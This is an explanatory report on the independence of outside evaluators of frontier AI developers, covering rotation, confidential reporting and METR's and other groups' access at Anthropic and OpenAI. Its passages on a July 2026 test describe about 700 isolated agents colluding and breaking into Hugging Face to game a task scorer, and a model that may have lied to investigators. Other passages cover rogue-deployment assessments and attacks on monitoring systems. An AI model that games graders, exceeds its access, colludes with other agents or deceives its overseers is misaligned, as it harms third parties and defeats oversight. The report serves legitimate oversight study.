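# Rotation and Confidential Reporting in the Independent Oversight of Frontier AI Developers

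## Who inspects frontier AI developers and what threatens their independence

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For several years some of them have let outside organisations test models before release. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies, with access to internal systems and staff. The developers mostly choose these outsiders, limit what they can see, and can remove certain information from the outsiders' publications.

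Examiners' dependence on the organizations they examine is an old problem in banking, nuclear power and accounting. One remedy is rotation, in which a new examiner takes over after a set time. Another is confidential reporting, in which the findings go to someone other than the examined organization. For example, the examiner may write a report at the end of the contract that the developer is never allowed to read. Whether either remedy would make findings about AI developers more reliable depends on what makes those findings unreliable.

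An evaluator is an outside person or organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices. An auditor checks claims or conduct against a stated standard, and an inspector is a public official who examines a regulated firm. Most of the outsiders who work with frontier developers are evaluators, even when companies and politicians call their work auditing. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that the science does not yet support talk of auditing and verifying. Companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

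### What an evaluator does

The most familiar part of an evaluator's job is testing a model. The evaluator gives it questions or scenarios and studies the responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure whether the model could do things like help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. AISI, the British government's testing body, described its schedule in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from its first years. It allowed one to two weeks for automated tests, including checking and write-up, about the same for manual probing, and several weeks for a full attempt by experts to break the safeguards. It also warned that the science was too young for such tests to certify a system as safe.

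Evaluators also read internal records and question staff, which lets them check whether a company follows its own rules. When METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Questioning the models could not have settled whether they had, because the answer depended partly on non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

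Testers who examine a finished model are examining a product, usually in a hurry. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can ask. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model but got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, such testing often needs twenty or more.

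An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or longer. With employee-like access, meaning access to tools, records and people close to that of a staff member, the evaluator can follow a model through training and ask why somebody made a decision. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, an insider can find out whether a troubling incident was an isolated failure or one of many. Working inside the developer also matters because models can cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety test before any release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

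### The field in December 2026

A few small groups, most of them nonprofits, inspect frontier AI developers under voluntary agreements. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. SecureBio and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, also work with Anthropic. In September, six technology companies signed a non-binding White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. That same month, California's governor signed the first state laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. When NPR looked at the field that autumn, no law required developers to undergo outside evaluation.

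Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated to NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The developers employ thousands of people, while METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The field also includes some for-profit firms, such as Vals AI, which builds tests for particular industries and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026.

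### How a developer can influence an evaluator without a bribe

The developer need not intend any of these pressures, and an honest evaluator can feel all of them.

The plainest threat to an evaluator's independence is payment by the developer. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, though it acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, as CNBC reported. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which gives it a further stake in the relationship. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it receives model access and tokens (the units in which companies meter use of a model) from several developers. It has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported. Anthropic's *An update on independent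 evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, including having no equity in the developer and no financial or operational dependence on it. Strict operational independence is hard to achieve because the developer owns the model being evaluated.

An evaluator that has already been paid for this year's work may still worry about next year's contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask before publishing an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Freedman worried that evaluators who rely on the big developers for revenue would start "rubber-stamping".

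The prospect of future access gives even evaluators who take no money from developers a reason to please them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short test windows and capped connections to the same cause. SecureBio's arrangement with Anthropic shows how ordinary caution can create this incentive. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of an Anthropic risk report under terms that require approval to publish, and Anthropic would consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the review, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

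An unfavourable finding does not automatically lead a developer to drop an evaluator. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it had given any other evaluator. But one case cannot show what evaluators soften or leave out, and METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, which makes it harder to drop than a newcomer.

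An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer some day has a reason not to annoy it, though the evidence for this threat is thinner. Most of the documented moves are from developers to evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI and that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. These moves prove only that the two sides hire from the same pool. An evaluator's owners could, in principle, have a similar incentive if they hope to sell the organisation to a developer, since a sale could bring them much more than any fee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

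Familiarity can make inspectors less independent even without any incentive, because people who share an office, friends and a way of thinking come to find each other's judgments reasonable. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation; METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety, doubts that the field can avoid such ties, because people with the right expertise will have crossed paths. An examiner's drift toward the interests of the party it examines, whether through incentives or familiarity,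 is usually called capture.

### Three meanings of "confidential"

Developers and evaluators use "confidential" for arrangements with different purposes, so a proposal for confidential reporting makes sense only if it specifies what information will be withheld and from whom.

Secrecy in these evaluations usually means keeping information from the public. Anthropic defends this by saying that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Developers usually rely on a redaction right, which lets them remove specified information before publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent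 reviews* reports that some contracts go further and forbid an evaluator to publish confidential information without the company's consent. Reuters reporters saw one such contract. In all these cases, the developer knows everything the evaluator wrote, but the public cannot check what was withheld.

An evaluator can keep a report secret from the developer it examines while letting a regulator, a board or some other body read it. So far, though, private reports in AI have tended to go to the developer. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose.

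Secrecy about who said something protects a source. The developer may read the finding, and so may the public, but neither learns which employee supplied it. METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews, and events at OpenAI show why an employee might want one. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, as CNBC reported. An anonymous interview does little good, however, if the company picks the interviewees. Under OpenAI's November agreements it can in many cases do so, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.)

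The end-of-contract report depends on being kept secret from the developer. It may also need to conceal its sources, since a developer that obtained a leaked copy would first try to identify the employee who talked.

### What each remedy can reach

Rotation can mean replacing the people or replacing the organisation. If METR sent six different employees to Anthropic next year, the people would change but METR's relationship with Anthropic would not. If another group replaced METR, both would change. The table compares these two forms of rotation, and a report that the developer cannot read, against each pressure.

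| Pressure | New people, same organisation | New organisation | Report the developer cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No effect | New recipient, same payer | Developer cannot tie the fee to the findings |
| Contract renewal | No effect | Removes it, if the term is fixed and the evaluator cannot return | Helps |
| Future access | No effect | Little, and may make it worse | Helps, unless the developer can guess the contents |
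| Future jobs | May make it worse | May make it worse | Helps a little |
| Familiarity | Helps most directly | Helps, if the staff do not follow the contract | No effect |

Rotation and confidential reporting differ most in how they address familiarity. An evaluator who has come to see things as the developer does will write the same report whoever reads it, because the evaluator isn't holding anything back. Confidential reporting can reveal only what evaluators already believe but are afraid to publish. Rotation brings in someone new to examine the same records, but it cannot make evaluators less afraid to publish what they believe.

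Rotation can make the prospect of a job with the developer a greater threat to evaluators' independence, because a fixed end date means that more evaluators will soon be looking for work while the developer is hiring. A better remedy for this threat is a cooling-off period after the engagement, during which evaluators may not work for the company they examined. This asks a real sacrifice of evaluators in a field of only a few dozen organisations.

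Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluation firms while they learn how its models operate and a working relationship forms. Under these current terms, a rotation rule that replaced METR with a new firm would replace an evaluator that can publish without approval with one that cannot, unless METR's publication rights passed to its successor.

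A developer may be able to identify the source of a confidential report without seeing it. Six people have employee-like access at Anthropic, so if a regulator suddenly asked about a training run that only they had studied, Anthropic would know the question came from one of them. Waiting until the contract ends lets an evaluator speak more freely, because the last fee has been paid, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

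Rotation and confidential reporting don't remove all of a developer's influence. Mother Jones found that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessment teams. A company with that power could approve their replacements too. Evaluators also can't report on records that the developer never showed them or that they had no time to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected such a team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total, and acknowledged handing much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than their own.

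## METR's team inside Anthropic

The six METR employees now working inside Anthropic arrived after a year of narrower examinations. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports. A METR employee had also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its work. An Anthropic employee had initiated that exercise.

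### The pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

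The companies received their private reports first. They could decide which non-public facts METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. METR considered this arrangement progress because earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports for approval.

A company could leave the pilot silently and for any reason until it had approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could have kept the findings from the public this way, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did so. The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a removal only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting detail was removed without notice.

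METR said it accepted this because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It stood by its conclusions, but wrote that this dependence affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main question.

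These admissions are unusually direct evidence that the wish for future access changes what an evaluator publishes. They also suggest that METR might have included the comparisons and the unflattering claims in a report that the companies could not read. But a company's reply is most needed when METR could not solidly defend a claim, and the company could not reply without seeing the report.

### Amodei's pledge and the choice of Accenture

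On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company to embedded evaluation without waiting for its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should improve their models more slowly and set out three steps for doing so. The first was to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, with METR as his example. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and he cited as a precedent the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

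Six days later Anthropic named Accenture, not METR, as its first embedded evaluator. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic would also pay for Accenture's work, as Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

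Accenture was already a customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a partner in deploying Anthropic's models, according to the blog post *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator* (claudenews, 2026). Anthropic presented Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as a strength. The blogger partly agreed, and added that a large consultancy can supply far more people than a small nonprofit. But an evaluator that earns money from installing a product has less reason to be neutral when it finds a problem with that product. An unfavourable finding could cost Accenture its evaluation fees and some of its client work, and replacing individual Faculty employees would not change that.

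On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking, among other things, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers, a condition Accenture would struggle to meet. AFP reported that Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

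### The October talks

Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One person said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

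Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had previously worked with that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. Both accounts may be right, because Anthropic was negotiating with several organisations and treats newcomers more strictly. Anthropic did not deny in its reply that it had sought control in some of the talks.

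The companies were worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources described two safeguards under discussion. The developer's employees would observe the embedded evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. Observers would protect secrets, but they would have a serious drawback, since an employee is unlikely to voice a safety complaint while a colleague is watching.

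Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a developer's methods for improving its models so quickly are a trade secret, but an outsider needs to know them to judge how quickly the danger is growing. No agreement can fully protect the secret and fully inform the public, so the two sides were bargaining over who would decide what to disclose in each case.

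### The terms announced on 15 October

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

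The team still has no access to three kinds of information: customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (the models' internal design). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that the team is kept separate from its colleagues at METR.

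Because METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, Anthropic does not pay for the team's work, though it provides equipment and desks.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what they covered. METR told Reuters that its report would openly describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations.

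The right to call a redaction unjustified gives METR some leverage, because a company risks a public complaint if it removes too much. That right is most useful when METR is willing to complain, but METR was reluctant to contest redactions in the pilot and still depends on Anthropic for access.

METR holds the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, as Reuters set them out.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
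|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge redactions publicly | None named |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio's current review, for example, covers only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters did not say which tier Faculty is in. Anthropic told Reuters only that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The evaluator that Anthropic pays therefore has less freedom to publish than METR, which is unpaid.

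### Length of stay, replacements and later jobs

In its account of the terms, Reuters does not say how long the six METR employees will stay. It mentions no rule for replacing them, no restriction on their later working for Anthropic, and no recipient for their findings other than the public. The contract may cover some of these matters, but nothing in the account suggests that Anthropic and METR agreed on rotation, a cooling-off period or a confidential reporting line.

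Amodei's word "ongoing" suggests that the team's stay has no fixed end. That would suit the work, because a team needs months to learn how a large company operates, and following a model from early training to release also takes time. But a longer stay would also give the team more time to become familiar with Anthropic's staff. In comments to Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit such a company, contrasted the team with the rotating staff who examine large banks.

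An open-ended stay also means that an evaluator might write an end-of-contract report only when the relationship breaks down, and readers might then suspect a grudge. A fixed term would make the report routine. Anthropic and METR could get the same effect by calling for a report whenever an employee leaves the team.

The wall between the team and the rest of METR limits how far Anthropic's secrets can spread, but it also makes team members harder to replace, because a METR employee who joins later may start with little knowledge of what the others have seen. If the wall is strict, METR's other staff also can't check whether the team has grown too trusting, so fresh judgment would come mainly from new members.

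### What METR found about the pace of research

On 5 November, three weeks after the October announcement, METR published its largest piece of work on Anthropic, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because AI that greatly accelerates AI development could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff and studied internal data on training methods, computing power, and the test results of unreleased models. It also received the company's forecasts for future models, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam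 McCandlish said that METR's work had begun well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

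An evaluator limited to released models would have missed part of this acceleration. Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

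METR found the cause of the acceleration harder to establish than its size. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it. METR estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helped them mainly as an assistant and seldom made important contributions on its own.

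In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers, and because a person who works faster does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. Some steps may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. In May, METR had similarly found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

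Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The index might exaggerate the acceleration because it focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It might also understate the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

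METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. This supports long engagements, since a team that left after a few days might have published one of its earlier assessments.

### What a reader can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms of this assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information. The redaction right it announced in October for the embedded team is narrower, so that team's reports may have less removed. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

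METR included a table of important evidence, showing which items it could and could not discuss. It wrote that every redaction that mattered to its conclusions was covered in the table or elsewhere in the report, although some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing, but not what it is. The effect of the redactions on four of METR's findings was as follows.

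| Finding | What the public received | What the public cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before | The estimate and its margin of error | The performance of models that Anthropic has not released |
| AI use causes most of the acceleration | An estimate of about 80%, with a warning | Exactly what is driving the speed-up |
| No significant bottleneck is in sight for 12 months | The conclusion and METR's doubts about it | The analysis of the individual bottlenecks |
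| Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration | METR's verdict and some details from the private version | The full private version |

Much of the missing material allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. But this ambiguity makes the redactions more harmful. An honest summary is a fair substitute for clear evidence, but another expert might reasonably read ambiguous evidence differently, and only METR and Anthropic had the chance to interpret it. METR itself wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

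The finding about the risk report shows what an evaluator can still contribute. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR worked through the figures in the private version and found that one important indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

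The numerical difference is small, and Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate. But the choice between "less than two" and "about two" matters because Anthropic's published safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the policy and the November report, the company had already crossed that threshold, as thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

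METR wrote that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). It published this criticism while Anthropic controlled both METR's access and the redactions, so the fear of losing access does not suppress every unwelcome finding. However, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

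### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and he promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis.

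The argument about a roadmap is serious. If a few research methods explain much of the acceleration, a report that named them would help every competitor. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from this secrecy, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. An outsider cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

Brinsa complained that the public had received a verdict without the evidence for it. The blogger thezvi particularly regretted the loss of the bottleneck analysis, because readers need it more than the headline figure to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Neither objection answers McCandlish's point about rivals, because full publication would satisfy the critics but might still speed up the race.

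Showing the redacted evidence to fewer people could partly address both concerns. McCandlish's reasons apply to competitors and to the public, which includes competitors. They apply much less to a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy, or to a second evaluator bound by the same agreement as METR. Either could read the redacted evidence and say whether it supported METR's conclusions. Neither would need to keep anything from Anthropic, which already knows what it redacted. This confidential reporting would check METR's judgment, while a report hidden from Anthropic would be for things METR hesitated to tell the company.

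### Moving evaluators between developers

The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would shape any rotation system, but its effect would depend on whether it applied to people or to whole organisations. Reuters did not list the ban among the terms announced in October.

A ban on individuals splitting their week between two developers would do little harm to rotation. A METR employee could still spend a year at Anthropic and then move to OpenAI, while a colleague went the other way. METR would still need separate teams, which is a real burden for so small an organisation.

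A ban on whole organisations would be far more disruptive. METR could not take up a post inside OpenAI until it had left Anthropic, so each developer would need its own qualified evaluator at all times. Developers would also have to coordinate when they changed evaluators. If OpenAI wanted METR to take over in January but Anthropic kept it until June, OpenAI would have to find another evaluator for five months or go without one. OpenAI's agreement with METR in November suggests that neither company has imposed a ban this broad.

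Either version would make comparison harder. An evaluator who knows two developers at the same time can see that one skips a check the other performs, or that both have made the same mistake. With rotation, the evaluator compares this year's practices at one company with last year's at another, and the older knowledge soon goes out of date because the field moves so quickly. METR's pilot covered four companies in the same month, which made such comparisons possible, although METR chose not to highlight them.

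A ban on simultaneous work would not do much to protect trade secrets either, because an evaluator who leaves Anthropic on Friday and starts at OpenAI on Monday still remembers what they learned at Anthropic. A developer worried about leaks would therefore want a gap between the two jobs, but evaluators are scarce, and gaps would leave fewer of them available. If evaluators worked for twelve months and then had to wait six before joining another developer, a third of them would be waiting at any time, and the field would need 50% more evaluators to do the same amount of embedded work.

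Anthropic also protects its secrets by excluding model architecture from what the team can see. Evaluators who haven't seen the architecture have less to reveal to a rival, so they can move to one sooner. But they must then judge a system's risks without knowing part of how it is built. Each company also has more reason to withhold information from evaluators when they move freely between companies.

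## OpenAI's four outside assessors

METR had worked inside OpenAI, though only for six days, before it moved a team into Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when roughly 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues to how an automated scorer would grade their tasks, some of which were impossible.

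### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done and why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the original plan was two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, after the investigators had raised questions about the data and noted gaps. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

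The extra visits gave the investigators much better evidence. According to the copy of the report that Redwood Research published, they first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200, covering the agents that had used the main message board. They then traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts, many of which had small gaps, captured slightly over 90% of that activity. They substantially revised their report after each return visit. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published conclusions based on a much smaller sample that the company had selected.

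Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read and summarise them. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

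The investigation was narrow. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add about whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. They agreed to leave out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved. The Decoder reported that METR had said a thorough investigation would need access to every model involved and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour.

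OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. This was still better than the arrangement in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. The private version of the Hugging Face report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

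OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. METR acknowledged that this concern affected their judgment during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

Rotation would do little about this concern. As long as investigations are voluntary, an evaluator who never expected to return to OpenAI might still soften a report so that other companies would keep inviting investigators. A confidential report would spare the developer public embarrassment, but a developer that knew the report was going to a regulator might be even less willing to let investigators in.

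### From Altman's pledge to four agreements

On 12 September, the day Amodei made his commitment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also expand outside evaluators' access, promising them "employee-like access", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). This went well beyond OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which defined outside assessments as evaluations of models that help confirm the company's safety claims.

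On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. METR and Apollo Research look for models that act against their developers' intentions. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord and described them as a first phase.

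The table below draws on OpenAI's announcement, as thezvi quoted it, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and reporting by Mother Jones and NPR.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitor and debug training runs by studying models' internals |
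| Team | Six people | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Duration | Four months | Not specified | Six weeks | Not specified |
| Access | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Who approves interviewees | OpenAI | Not specified | OpenAI | Not specified |
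| Publication | Two reports | Findings | Findings, except results about internal-only models | Findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Who may redact | OpenAI, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Mother Jones did not specify which of the teams need OpenAI's approval for their individual members.

METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. OpenAI chose the training run, and METR can set its own priorities within it. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not settled the scope of that assessment.

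None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi pointed out. Amodei had listed such checks among the main jobs of an embedded evaluator. Goodfire's role also looked to thezvi much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make the models safer, but a team that reports mainly to the developer's own researchers is closer to a consultant than to an independent check.

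### What Apollo can do with an employee's warning

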